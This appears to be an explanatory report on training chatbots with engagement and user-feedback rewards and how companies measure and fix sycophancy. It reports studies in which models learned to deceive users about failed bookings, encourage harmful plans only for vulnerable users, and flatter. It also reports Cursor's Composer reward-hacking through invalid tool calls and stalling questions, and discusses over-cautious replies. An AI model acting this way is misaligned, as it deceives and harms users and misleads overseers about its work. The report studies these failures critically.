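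In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that feedback from users who liked the model had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

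People briefed on the decision to retire GPT-4o gave The Wall Street Journal another reason for it. According to To Vima, officials had said in internal meetings that OpenAI found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but developers could still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

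## Training chatbots on engagement and user feedback

OpenAI mixed thumbs-up clicks with several other reward signals when it trained GPT-4o. Some companies have relied on users' behaviour much more directly. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, scored replies by whether people kept talking. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its model as often as every five hours on programmers' reactions to the model's output.

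Signals like these cost little to collect because the app already records them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that hiring people to rank tens of thousands of replies for each new system is slow and expensive. Their dataset from Chai's logs had 50 million entries.

There is usually more than one way for training to raise the metric a company chooses. A company that rewarded long chats could end up rewarding bad answers, because a user may send another message when the last reply was wrong and they have to ask again, as well as when it was interesting. Having to ask again is common with a general assistant. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of them were further attempts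 at an earlier request, with a correction or clarification.

Ratings have weaknesses besides users' liking for flattery, which misled OpenAI. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users often can't see what the chatbot did, for example that a booking failed. A few users may also praise harmful replies on purpose to encourage more of them.

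### Longer chats on Chai

Chai's experiment used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The team had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They then kept the chatbot unchanged and added a reward model, a smaller model that predicts how engaging a reply will be.

Irvine and colleagues took the reward model's training labels from what users did. In one version, every reply in a conversation counted as engaging except the last one or the last few, on the assumption that those had made the user leave. In another, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

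The first kind of label, which depends on whether the user keeps chatting, is crude. It marks a reply as a failure if the user stopped because their bus arrived, and as a success if the reply upset the user enough that they wrote back to argue.

For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing among only four replies limits how far the reward model can change what users see. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies contain a plea for the user not to leave, and the reward model always scores those highest. At least one of four replies would contain such a plea about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), so users would see one nearly four times as often. Reinforcement learning could push the share much higher because it changes the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards reinforcement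 learning, and planned to keep retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations.

The team ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without the reward model. To measure chat length, they counted users' messages per conversation for at least 12 hours. To measure retention, they recorded how many users in groups of at least 10,000 new users came back on the 30th day. One 30-day test compared three small reward models.

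| What the reward model predicted | Change in chat length | Change in requests for a new reply | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Chai published these as relative changes, without the actual rates, and the retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If, for example, 10% of new users would have returned on day 30 without the reward model, the best version would have raised that to about 13%, or 300 more people in every 10,000.

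Chat length was a poor predictor of whether users came back. The reward model trained on continued chats lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected made conversations only slightly longer but improved retention twice as much.

User ratings helped least because 84% of rated replies received the top rating of four stars, which did little to separate good replies from ordinary ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on chat length, while models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened chats by 9% to 10%.

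The largest gain in the paper's tables was a 51% increase in conversation length, which came from a bigger reward model trained on 12 million examples of continued chats. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, which the tables don't support, and in places the text has an "X" where a number should be. The main finding is probably still sound, because the gains appeared in several separate tests and grew steadily with the amount of training data.

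Chai didn't measure whether the extra conversation was good for users, for example by asking whether they felt better or lonelier, or whether they had meant to spend so long on the app. The team also didn't report which kinds of reply the reward model scored highest, so it is unclear whether the model was selecting better stories or more emotional pressure. Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right goal for a chatbot meant to entertain, and for some users it may be. But Chai's chatbots also act as friends and mentors. Someone who returns every day to an artificial friend may be enjoying it or may have stopped seeing real friends, and the retention figure would be the same either way.

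### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied what a model would learn if some users approved of harmful replies. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so they used language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to conversations they especially liked or disliked, and the team then trained the model on those ratings.

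They built four situations:

- In therapy-style chats, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft and approved if the chatbot encouraged it.
- In booking chats, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if it told them.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. If they did it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
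- In political chats, users approved of replies that agreed with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks of choices that users were undecided about. It agreed with political views, however extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after the same training.

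This result is not very surprising, because the team had designed the users to reward these replies. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. In their more important experiment, most users were sensible. In the therapy-style chats, the chatbot could read a short background description of each user. A small share of the descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice.

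To see why training leads to this result, suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable and each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of reply they like.

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 980 others | Approvals from 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

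The third row has the most approvals, so training pushes the model towards it as long as something in the conversation separates the two groups. The model doesn't need an explicit label, since Williams and colleagues found the same effect when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A company that watched only the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might count the change as an improvement.

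Their attempts to prevent the behaviour mostly failed. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. The added data also improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a written constitution and a five-point harm scale with a low cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none worked well in every setting. In the therapy-style and political chats, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the model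 from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini had trouble recognising this as a problem, and a human reviewer might too.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original, and they never did when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Standard tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those the model saw in training, which only the company that trained the model can easily do.

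The study's weak point is the simulated users, whose reactions the team chose. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful encouragement, or how reliably a chatbot could recognise them. The team also trained its models on approval until approval stopped rising. A company would normally combine approval with other signals and stop sooner. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, though Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. GPT-4o's flattery, though milder than anything in their experiments, suggests the risk isn't confined to simulated users.

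### Cursor's five-hour training loop

User feedback should be more useful for training in programming, because users usually find out quickly when code doesn't work. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs offline tests for regressions. If the model passes, Cursor releases it. The whole process takes about five hours, so the feedback concerns almost the same model that Cursor is adjusting. Training on reactions to an older version would be harder, and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

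Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Part of it comes from the edits that Composer makes to a user's code, and the A/B results for Composer 1.5 suggest Cursor's other priorities. The new version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The faster replies may explain some of the drop in complaints, since Chai had found that a one-second delay shortened chats by 3%. Cursor gave no sample size or margin of error.

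Composer learned to exploit at least two loopholes in its reward. One involved tool calls, which a coding model uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so training penalized failed attempts but not invalid calls. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor closed the loophole by counting these calls as failures.

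The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Composer got a bad score for a bad edit but none for code it didn't write, so it put off risky edits by asking the user something instead. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0 (the numbers are invented). If the chance that the user keeps an edit is *p*, the expected reward for editing is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

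The expected reward for editing, 2*p* − 1, is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, so the model scores higher by asking about every task it is more likely than not to get wrong. It can keep asking, because a second question also earns 0. If Cursor subtracted 0.4 for each question, editing would score higher than asking whenever 2*p* − 1 was above −0.4, or *p* above 0.3, and the model would attempt more of the hard tasks. If the penalty were too high, the model would stop asking even when a request was unclear. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits, and the rate was falling steeply. It changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but didn't publish the new formula.

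Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Users with work to finish complain, and their complaints act as bug reports for each loophole. This argument is reasonable for code, where Cursor usually hears from the user within an hour. But Jackson and colleagues add that the reward must truly capture what users want, and in the Chai and Williams experiments it didn't. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged a bad decision may not find out for months, and may never connect the decision to the chatbot.

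If Cursor's agent works alone for hours, users will react less often, but they will be judging a finished result, which Cursor expects to be a clearer signal. Cursor has since become part of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and said it had trained the model alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Grok 4.1: preferred and more sycophantic

A model's approval score and safety score can move in opposite directions, as they did with Grok 4.1, an earlier Grok model. From November 1 to 14, 2025, Musk's company xAI quietly gave early versions of the model to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. People preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). xAI had trained it using other AI models to grade replies for style, personality and helpfulness, along with some human feedback,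 rather than simply training it to win clicks.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report published the same day, contains less flattering numbers. One test asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, to see whether the model agrees. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to say something it has elsewhere treated as false, the dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. The 3-point rise could be chance, but the 6-point rise probably isn't.

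xAI reported in the same document that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and less sycophantic, and that the training worked. Both statements can be true if the model would otherwise have been even worse, but xAI didn't publish a version without the training for comparison. The preference rate and the sycophancy rate also don't prove that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them. Its replies had changed in other ways. When a user wrote that they missed their cat, the new model's answer was longer, warmer and more specific than the old one's. To separate the causes, xAI could have checked whether Grok 4.1 won more often in conversations where it agreed with a user's mistake.

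By April 2026, xAI was lowering the reward for sycophantic or dishonest replies in proportion to how serious another model judged the sycophancy or dishonesty to be. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows large improvements on most of its tests. The Grok 4.20 figures are for its single-agent mode, and xAI used a modified version of the MASK benchmark.

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
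|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a user's wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Says things it has treated as false (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Answers differently for users with opposite beliefs | 0.36 | Not reported | 0.35 |

Grok's results hardly changed on the last test, which is the closest to ordinary use. xAI takes the opening of a real conversation, such as a question about UFO sightings, and makes two versions, one in which the user says they believe in aliens and one in which they say they don't. Grok's answers still differed substantially in about a third of such pairs. Some of the difference may be harmless tailoring, but the result suggests that training had mostly fixed the more obvious kind of sycophancy. A low score on the wrong-answer test is also limited reassurance, because that test comes from the same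 work by Anthropic as the sycophancy tests that failed to expose the manipulative models in the Williams study.

### What feedback can teach a model

Users' reactions still have value. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of user messages corrected or refined an earlier request, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Corrections are also more informative. "Could you label the y-axis?" identifies a specific fault, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that the user was unhappy.

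Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on users' corrections. They had the model rewrite its reply using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. A grader judged how well the Llama model's replies and ChatGPT's original ones suited the user, and preferred the Llama model's in 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards.

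However, the users' corrections added only about 6 of the 19.5 points. When the team had Llama write a fresh reply without seeing the correction, and trained on that, the win rate still reached 46.3%. The corrections may have been less useful than they would be in a real product, because users had written them about ChatGPT's replies and the team applied them to Llama's replies to the same requests.

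The team discarded low-quality examples, including any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original. The win rate rose by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. Raw user feedback includes careless requests and contradictions. The filter depends on the reward model, and if that model scores flattery highly, flattering rewrites will pass. The evaluation covered personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not sycophancy.

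The team's other method carries more risk. It summarises a user's long-term preferences and scores replies by how well they fit. Most people would want a chatbot to remember that they like short answers, but a chatbot that adapts to each user's profile also has the information to single out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues warn that users could unintentionally train it to behave harmfully only towards people like themselves.

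*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a more pessimistic view of training on user approval. In both public chat collections it examined, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise the model when it didn't refuse an improper request. The researchers also trained two small models to produce more of what users praised and less of what they criticised, with mixed results. One of the models, Vicuna, barely improved on an easy test and did worse on a hard one.

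The same researchers also had GPT-4o mini write better answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer, and trained the models on the new answers. This helped on the easy test when the new answers took the complaint into account. On the hard test, the models did at least as well when the researchers picked the requests at random. Complaints helped locate a model's mistakes but didn't reliably help fix them. GPT-4o mini also detected only about 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback.

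Most people also never click to give feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reply without a click as unlabelled instead of disliked, and checks the resulting models on safety tests. Its experiments use simulated clicks, and only good replies can be recorded as approved. The method may correct for users who give no feedback, but these experiments can't show whether it would correct for users who approve flattering replies.

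In the safer designs, approval alone never decides the outcome. Cursor gets its feedback from people who can check the work, and it watches for sudden changes in the model's behavior. xAI subtracts a penalty for sycophancy. In 2026 Anthropic used thumbs feedback on Claude only to choose which conversations to test, so a thumbs-up from a flattered user could not reward the flattery. A company that does train on approval could also compare the model's replies to different kinds of users to check whether a small group gets worse advice than everyone else.

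### What OpenAI watches

In August 2025, three months after explaining the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company had begun showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it had "changed how we use feedback" after that update, but didn't explain how.

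In its August statement, OpenAI keeps one engagement measure, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. In early 2023, Nick Turley's product team had hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries was controversial inside OpenAI at the time. By April 2025 the rate of return had become an important measure, and two months after the August statement OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users.

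There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used return visits as a reward signal. But choosing between model versions by how many users come back still selects for return visits, as happened with the sycophantic update. Rejecting time spent as a goal doesn't remove this risk. In Chai's test, the reward model that barely lengthened conversations increased the number of returning users by twice as much as the one that lengthened them most.

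Return visits may be a poor measure of how much ChatGPT helps people, because the users who add most to daily visits may include many who are doing badly. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

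## OpenAI's 2025 revision of ChatGPT's responses to distressed users

Some of the people who relied on ChatGPT most were in distress, and it sometimes answered them badly. In August 2025, after more than a month of growing reports about users with delusions, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had fallen short in recognising signs of delusion, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*.

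When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it did not yet have a reliable way to measure emotional dependency and mental distress among users. It wrote that both were hard to measure, partly because they were very important but seemed to be rare. On October 3 it released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. On October 27 it published its measurements, along with new rules in the Model Spec.

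### Defining a bad reply

OpenAI described its method in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff map the ways a conversation could harm someone, then use tests, user research and data from real conversations to find where those harms occur. Outside clinicians check the definitions of these harms. Engineers retrain the model and change the product, then staff measure again to see whether the changes worked.

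OpenAI concentrated on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

For these areas, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. It uses them to train and grade the model. The emotional-reliance taxonomy, for example, has to distinguish someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT from someone whose attachment to it is displacing friends or obligations.

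OpenAI described the taxonomies only briefly, but the examples in its October 2025 Model Spec show how fine the distinctions can be. In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems untroubled, ChatGPT may call this interesting and ask whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what the user is thinking. If the user adds that the experience is becoming stressful, OpenAI rates the same reply lower because it ignores the distress. ChatGPT should then suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. In both cases, ChatGPT violates the spec if it agrees that the newscasters are reading the user's mind.

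OpenAI drew more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from its Global Physician Network to help with the revision. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, and some rated the replies of different models. The clinicians who judged the new model therefore came from the same pool as those who helped define a good answer.

While this work was under way, OpenAI announced a stopgap in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently. After the October update, OpenAI judged GPT-5 Instant just as good on these conversations and began sending them there for a faster answer, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI picks the second model for its better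 behaviour, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's fallback. ChatGPT tells users which model is answering only if they ask.

### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence that the October model was better.

| Area | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in production traffic | Compliant replies on hard test conversations, by automated grader | Fall in undesired replies, by clinicians' ratings |
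|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

The middle column is easier to compare with the others when converted to a reduction in failures. On the psychosis test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The equivalent reductions are 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The three methods therefore give roughly similar reductions for self-harm (65%, 61% and 52%) but widely different ones for psychosis (65%, 89% and 39%).

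The figures differ partly because the production and automated ones compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians' figures compare it with GPT-4o. heise online's *ChatGPT* describes the change of comparison model as puzzling, and OpenAI didn't explain it. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did, the clinicians would have had less improvement to find.

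The automated grader and the clinicians also judge replies by different standards. The grader applies OpenAI's own definitions, which the company had just trained the model to follow. Clinicians rely on their own views of what helps a patient, and OpenAI found that they reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

Disagreement of that size can shrink a measured improvement. Suppose the update cut bad replies from 50% to 10% of the total, and each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). They would label 50% of the old replies as bad, but also 22% of the new ones, because they would mistake some good replies for bad ones. The measured fall would be 56% instead of 80%.

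Some of the clinicians' disagreements are probably about what a person in crisis needs rather than random errors, and more ratings wouldn't settle those. Agreement of 71% to 77% is also weaker than it looks, because two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would still agree 68% of the time. OpenAI calls this agreement "fair", but it didn't publish the share of replies that clinicians approved, which readers would need to judge that description.

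The production figures come closest to what users experienced, but they are the hardest to check. OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which it acknowledges are so rare that small changes in method can change the results substantially. The 65% fall for self-harm also happened while the company was adding other safeguards, so it can't be attributed to retraining alone.

OpenAI published these reductions without the underlying failure rates. This misled at least one news site, heise online, which concluded that more than 20% of replies still fell short after the update. An 80% reduction leaves a fifth of the earlier failures, not a fifth of all replies.

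### Production Benchmarks

The automated scores for psychosis and emotional reliance match those of two new test sets in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). These test sets are part of Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's harder tests based on production conversations.

OpenAI explained a few weeks later that the test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models in their earlier turns. For example, an older model might have spent 40 messages agreeing that the user has discovered a secret code. The model under test receives the whole transcript and writes the next reply. To pass, it must stop agreeing, even though the earlier replies, which appear to be its own, all agree with the user. This is a fair test of a real danger because ChatGPT also sees its earlier replies in long chats.

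The August GPT-5 passed only 27% of the mental-health conversations, a poor result on near-worst cases. These cases don't represent conversations in general, so heise online's article was wrong to imply from this score that ChatGPT gave bad replies to 73% of users with signs of psychosis.

The jump also looks larger because OpenAI built both test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. It created them for the October release and ran the August model on them afterwards. Scores on its older test sets changed much less. The score for requests showing an intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

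Outsiders can't tell how closely the test conversations resemble the training examples. Willison complained that OpenAI published Production Benchmarks scores with "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names. If the test conversations are very similar to the training examples, a score of 0.926 may overstate how well the model responds to delusions OpenAI didn't anticipate.

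### New rules and new release tests

OpenAI published the revised Model Spec 24 days after releasing the model it had trained to behave this way. It described the changes as making long-standing goals more explicit. In the document's introduction, OpenAI commits to keep updating the Model Spec with lessons from serving users, as it did in October.

OpenAI widened the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under the revised section, ChatGPT should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing an ungrounded belief that could lead to distress. In one example, a user who has gone two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to get closer to "universal truths". Listing flights would normally be appropriate, but here it is a violation. ChatGPT should instead suggest resting and talking to someone the user trusts.

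A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Respect real-world ties", forbids ChatGPT from any kind of relationship that weakens the user's ability or desire to have relationships with other people. The rule contrasts with a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The section has root authority, the highest level in the Model Spec, so neither users nor developers can switch it off.

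OpenAI kept revising the rules after October. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified how ChatGPT should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI added the new test sets to its standard release checks with GPT-5.1. In March 2026 it added a second kind of test, in which a simulated user responds to the model, so the conversation can go differently each time. Graders check every reply in these conversations, but only the final reply in Production Benchmarks. The new method can therefore catch a model that responds well at first but gradually gives in to the user.

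The results are hard to follow over time, as the scores of a single model, GPT-5.3 Instant, show.

| Safety report | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.911 |
| May 2026 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| August 2026 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |

Between May and August, the share of ChatGPT's self-harm replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 7.6% to 18.4%. These figures come from different reports, and OpenAI warns against comparing them because its policies, graders and test data change, so only scores from the same report show whether one model is better than another. The mental-health test may also soon stop being useful, since GPT-5.2 Instant already had a perfect score in the first results OpenAI published.

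### Carrying warning signs between conversations

Each of these tests covers a single conversation, but a person in crisis may open several. Someone might write on Monday about wanting to die, then start a new chat on Wednesday with a question that would be ordinary from anyone else. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer in October 2025 that the company wanted its models to draw on past conversations in such cases.

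OpenAI described its solution in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise replies. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary, how far back it should go and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

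In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. When the signs built up within a single long conversation, the improvements were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI published no starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. If 40% of replies were safe before, a 50% improvement could mean that 60% were safe afterward or, if OpenAI was counting percentage points, 90%.

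OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary can make ChatGPT more cautious with a user in a later chat, and the user may not know why.

OpenAI compared everyday replies written with and without the safety summaries. Quality was broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't make ChatGPT worse for most people. It is weaker evidence about the people most likely to be harmed by a mistake, such as a crime novelist who discusses a murder in one chat and asks about medicines in the next, because they would have little effect on an average over everyday chats. OpenAI could measure the effect on them directly by counting how often ChatGPT refuses later harmless questions from people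 who have a safety summary.

### Objections

Casey Newton of Platformer, who discloses that his partner works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomed the October figures but noted that clinicians still found many bad replies. He also criticised a reply that OpenAI had presented as a good example. When a user said they preferred talking to AI over real people, ChatGPT gently recommended human company, then asked what made conversations with it feel easier or better. Newton doubted that inviting a compliment would loosen the user's attachment. The reply was exemplary by OpenAI's standard, so a grader applying that standard would not have caught the problem.

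Newton also asked for updated data within six months to a year on whether the harms had become less common. The October figures can't show this because they measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and a user may ignore a compliant reply. OpenAI's later estimates for ordinary traffic also concern replies, and the company still does the measuring itself.

Clinicians, companies and families also disagree about what a good reply is. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI instructed its model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. The October Model Spec still contains that instruction. OpenAI considers changing the subject a failure of care, and lists "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as an example of a reply that violates the spec.

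Training ChatGPT to respond to distress could also make it too cautious with other users, a serious risk given how many people use it. If ChatGPT mistook 1% of its other users for people in crisis, it would give about 8 million people a week an unneeded helpline number or warning. That is more than six times the 1.2 million who show signs of suicidal intent. The safety scores in the October addendum would not reveal this problem, and OpenAI published no test of over-caution with that update.

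It is unclear whether the October training made ChatGPT too cautious, but OpenAI soon worked on making it less cautious. GPT-5.3 Instant, the March 2026 update meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both the simulated conversations and the hard set. It also did not clearly fix excessive caution. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations, the new model got better at asking for missing information in general, but it scored 10.1 points lower on asking for context before referring someone to professional care.

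## Anthropic's 2026 study of personal advice and the retraining of Claude

Most people who bring a personal problem to a chatbot want help with an ordinary decision rather than a crisis, such as whether to take a job, move abroad or text somebody back. Even then, a reply that simply takes their side can leave them worse off. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published on April 30, Anthropic reported how often Claude gave such replies in real conversations and how it used the finding to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models for the same fault, whereas its 2024 work with Clio had stopped at finding the classifiers' errors.

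### From a million chats to 37,657

Anthropic took a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". Requests for facts or for a general opinion didn't count. That left 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the 639,000.

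Filtering for unique users keeps a few heavy users from dominating the results. But if the filter keeps only one conversation per person, someone who asked Claude about the same marriage 40 times counts once, and flattery may affect that person most.

Software sorted the conversations into nine topics. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality made up most of the rest. A conversation about the cost of a divorce was counted under whichever topic was more prominent.

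Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. In relationship chats, Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong although it had heard only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

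### Why Anthropic started with relationships

The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, but Anthropic trained on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

Relationships made up 12% of the 37,657 conversations, or about 4,520, and a quarter of those is about 1,130. Spirituality had a higher rate, so it would have needed about 2,970 conversations, 7.9% of the total, to reach the same count. Anthropic reports that relationships had the highest count, so spirituality's share must have been smaller than 7.9%. The table assumes 4% for illustration.

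| Topic | Conversations | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations | Overall rate if Anthropic fixed this topic completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 4,520 | 25% | 1,130 | 6.0% |
| Spirituality (assumed 4% share) | 1,510 | 38% | 570 | 7.5% |
| All guidance | 37,657 | 9% | 3,390 | – |

Relationship conversations therefore accounted for about a third of all the sycophancy but only an eighth of the conversations, and eliminating sycophancy in them would lower the overall rate about twice as much as eliminating it in conversations about spirituality.

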